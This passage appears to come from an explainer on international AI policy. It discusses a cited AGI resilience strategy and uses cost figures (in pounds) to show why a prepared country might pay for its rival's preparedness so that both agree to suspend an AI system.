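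A country can start preparing without any agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems and the infrastructure around them more resilient, without trying to slow AI progress or win a race. This addresses the fear that preparing means falling behind. But resilience doesn't give a country any power over a system running abroad, so on the figures in the table, the country would still need its rival to act.

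The rival's preparation matters as much as a country's own. If only one of the two countries is prepared, the unprepared one loses £120 billion by keeping the agreement and £80 billion by breaking it, so it will probably break the agreement. The prepared country loses £100 billion if neither suspends the system and £40 billion if both do. It would therefore gain by paying for its rival's food stores and backup power if this cost less than £60 billion and made the rival willing to suspend the system.
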